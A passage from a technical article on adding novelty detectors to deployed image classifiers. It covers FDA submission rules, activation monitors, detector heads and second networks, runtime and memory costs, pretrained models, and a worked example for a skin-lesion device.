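Adding a detector may require a submission to FDA even if the classifier is unchanged. FDA also advises that a submission is likely to be required for a change intended to mitigate a known risk, or for a new control needed to prevent serious harm. A novelty detector that prevents misdiagnoses could be both. A redundant safeguard would probably be neither if existing safeguards already address the hazard.

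Changing a threshold can also require a new 510(k). One of FDA's examples is a surgical robot that stops when its two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer raises that amount to reduce false stops and concludes from its own analysis that the new value is safe. It still has to submit a new 510(k) because it has changed a control that prevents serious harm. Loosening a novelty detector's threshold to reduce false alarms closely resembles this change.

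A manufacturer that expects to retrain can ask FDA for permission in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) covers plans that set out the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission each time. The 2024 edition lists failure to meet the plan's performance criteria as an example of a deviation, and a significant change that deviates from the plan likely needs its own submission. Average accuracy does not measure negative flips, so a careful manufacturer would also set a limit on those in the plan.

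### Monitors, heads and second networks

Several designs train a detector on data without changing the classifier. They differ in what information the detector receives and how much extra computation it does.

A monitor can run in parallel with the classifier and check the activations in its hidden layers. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes one such monitor. To build it, the developer runs the training inputs through the network, keeps those that it classifies correctly, and sorts each class into clusters with similar activations. For each cluster, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each activation, and these ranges form a box. When a new input arrives, the network predicts a class as usual, and the monitor accepts the prediction only if the activations fall inside one of the boxes for that class.

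The design needs access to the hidden layers and a labelled dataset, which doesn't have to be the original training set. It takes little computing time on small networks. On a laptop, Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor for handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 in about three minutes, and each check took less than a millisecond.

The boxes may be much too strict on large networks, however. If a class has *m* training images, the chance that a new image of that class falls outside their range on one activation is at most 2/(*m* + 1). For an ImageNet class with 1,300 images, that is 0.15%. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, and if they varied independently, about 96% of known images would fall outside the range on at least one. Real features are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but Henzinger and colleagues had a similar problem with a traffic-sign dataset that had fewer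 than 1,000 images per class, and they had to enlarge the boxes by 10%. An operator can choose the enlargement, like any other threshold, using held-out known inputs.

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance,

*max_i |a_i − c_i| / r_i*,

where *c_i* is the centre of the cluster on activation *i*, and *r_i* is half the width of its box. Suppose the dogs from the earlier four-feature example have their centre at (1, 5, 1, 0), with half-widths of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5. The photograph of the dog gets a distance of 0.5, the car 1.5 and the wolf 2. With the threshold at 1, the monitor accepts the dog and rejects the other two.

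Lukina and colleagues' monitor also sends each rejected input to a person for a label. It uses these labels to adjust its thresholds for each class, and retrains a copy of the network when it has collected enough examples of a new class. The main drawback is that someone who knows the right answer must be available in real time, and Lukina and colleagues point out that in medical imaging there may be no such person. They also keep a sample of the training data, because networks that learn new classes tend to forget the old ones.

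A head on frozen features is a small classifier that takes features from the penultimate layer and predicts "known" or "novel". The developer trains it on known inputs and outliers while keeping the earlier layers fixed. In the shared-network detectors of Bitterwolf and colleagues, by contrast, the extra output also shaped the features. A linear head on ResNet-50 has only 2,049 parameters. A head on frozen features can't recover evidence that the original classifier has discarded, and it may learn to recognise only the outliers it trained on.

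A second network used only for detection avoids the first weakness, because it works from the input and can learn its own features. It is also the only one of these designs that works when the operator can see nothing but the predicted class. The developer can train it with any of the losses that reduce classification accuracy, since the system never uses the labels it predicts. A background-class network with PostMax, the two-stage remedy for magnitude collapse, could be used as the detector without replacing the deployed classifier.

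The second network will sometimes predict a different class from the classifier. Yan and colleagues note that two ResNet-152s with the same 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, trained from different starting points, differ on 10.4% of images. When the predictions differ, a score such as GHOST, which compares the input with a predicted class, would be testing a different label from the one the system reports. The operator could reject these inputs, but this would also reject more known inputs, so the threshold has to allow for it.

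The table gives the approximate overhead of adding each design to a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, assuming four bytes per number and one box per class for the monitor.

| Design | Extra work per image | Extra storage | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel monitor | About 4,000 comparisons | 16 MB | One pass over labelled known images |
| Linear head on frozen features | About 2,000 multiplications | 8 KB | One pass over known images and outliers, then a small training run |
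| Second ResNet-50 | About 4 billion multiplications | 100 MB | A full training run |

The second network doubles the computation, but it may not double the waiting time if the operator has the hardware to run both networks at once.

### Running time and memory

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues timed detectors for OpenOOD v1.5 on batches of 200 images, using a ResNet-50 and a single graphics processor. The largest softmax probability, the largest logit and ReAct added little to the network's running time. Rotation prediction, ASH, the nearest-neighbour score and CIDER could be orders of magnitude slower.

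The result for ASH probably reflects the code or the hardware more than the method. SCALE has to find the largest activations in the same way, and it was hardly slower than the plain energy score in Guglielmo and Masana's timings. The nearest-neighbour score's slowness has more to do with the method. Comparing one image with all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, more than half as many as ResNet-50 uses to process an image. An approximate search or a smaller sample of training images would reduce that number.

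Memory differs even more. The table shows what each detector has to store for the same network.

| Detector | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, largest logit, energy | A threshold | Negligible |
| GHOST | A mean and a standard deviation for each feature and class | 16 MB |
| COSTARR | One vector of 4,096 numbers per class | 16 MB |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and one covariance matrix | 25 MB |
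| Nearest neighbour | The features of every training image | 10.5 GB |

Zhang and colleagues list Mahalanobis among the methods that need a lot of memory because it uses the training features, but it needs those features only while the developer is fitting it.

Stored features can also be a privacy risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to extract information about the training images from detectors that rely on representations of them, such as nearest neighbour and SHE. This risk could rule out a nearest-neighbour detector for a hospital, however accurate it is.

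### Large pretrained models

Many operators now build on a large pretrained model instead of training their own network. They can freeze the pretrained model and attach a score or a small head, or they can fine-tune it.

CLIP can classify images without any training on the operator's classes. It converts the image and each class name into vectors, then chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. The similarities take the place of logits, so the operator can apply a softmax score without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with a vision transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet. CLIP was much better at detecting far novelty, but neither was clearly better on near novelty. They thought it too early to draw conclusions, because most detectors didn't yet work with CLIP.

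Keeping the model frozen protects its other uses but can make detection worse. Müller and Hein applied the Mahalanobis distance to transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, before and after fine-tuning on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning improved detection for every model. On NINCO, the best frozen models had an FPR95 of about 40%, compared with less than 30% for the best fine-tuned ones. The frozen models also had an FPR95 of 40% to 90% on the simple synthetic images.

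This fine-tuning trained the model to classify, not to reject, and it helped reliably only with the right settings. Müller and Hein recommend models pretrained with a larger weight decay and then fine-tuned at a low learning rate. They suggest that the low rate preserves the structure of the pretrained features. Training a pretrained model to reject outliers could disturb that structure, although they didn't test this.

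The same options exist for language models. Suppose a company uses one to sort customers' messages into ten departments. The company can use the probabilities that the model assigns to the ten department names as a score, or train a probe, which is a small head that takes the model's hidden activations as input. Neither changes the model's answers. Fine-tuning the model to answer "none of these" is riskier because it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. If the company also uses the model to translate messages and draft replies, it has to retest those tasks as well as the sorting. It could avoid this by using the fine-tuned copy only as a detector, but it would then have to run two models. The results from image models are little help in predicting how large the side effects of fine-tuning would be.

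### A worked case

Suppose a manufacturer sells an FDA-cleared device that uses a ResNet-50 to sort photographs of skin lesions into eight classes with 88% accuracy. Clinics report that it also gives confident labels to conditions outside the eight. The manufacturer has the weights but no longer has the training photographs. It has 6,000 newer photographs, all labelled and from the known classes.

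Retraining would be difficult without the training set, and it would change some labels that doctors rely on. The manufacturer can read the activations, so it considers GHOST and a simpler alternative, the largest logit. It fits GHOST on about 4,000 of the photographs, sets the threshold on 999 and keeps 1,000 for the final test. GHOST has to store only eight sets of means and standard deviations, which take up about 130 KB.

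To choose between the two scores, the manufacturer collects photographs of tattoos, healthy skin and several rare conditions. It will use GHOST only if GHOST does at least as well as the largest logit on every kind. For the final test it holds back other kinds of novelty, including frames from a faulty camera and rare conditions that played no part in the choice. It fixes the pass marks before looking at the results:

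| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Labels before rejection, on all 6,000 known photographs | Identical to those of the old system |
| Rejections among the 1,000 test photographs | Between 30 and 70 |
| Correctly labelled photographs among those rejections | No more than 30 |
| 300 frames from a faulty camera | None accepted |
| 200 photographs of rare conditions | No more than 80 accepted |

A single changed label would mean a programming error. The target is 50, and the range from 30 to 70 allows for chance, since the calibration and test samples together give a standard deviation of about 10. The limit of 30 keeps the correct classification rate on the test photographs no more than three points below the accuracy. The manufacturer would also check the rejections class by class, since they could all fall on one kind of lesion. If the detector really accepted 1% of faulty frames, it would have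 only a 5% chance of passing the camera test. The limit for rare conditions is a clinical judgement that depends on how much harm a missed one does.

If GHOST passes every test except the one on rare conditions, the manufacturer should try a second network before retraining the classifier. Retraining would have to satisfy the break-even rule, with negative flips counted separately. Even the scoring method probably needs a new 510(k), because its purpose is to reduce a known risk. The manufacturer could use that submission to request a change control plan for later threshold adjustments, so it can recalibrate when clinics start using a new camera.
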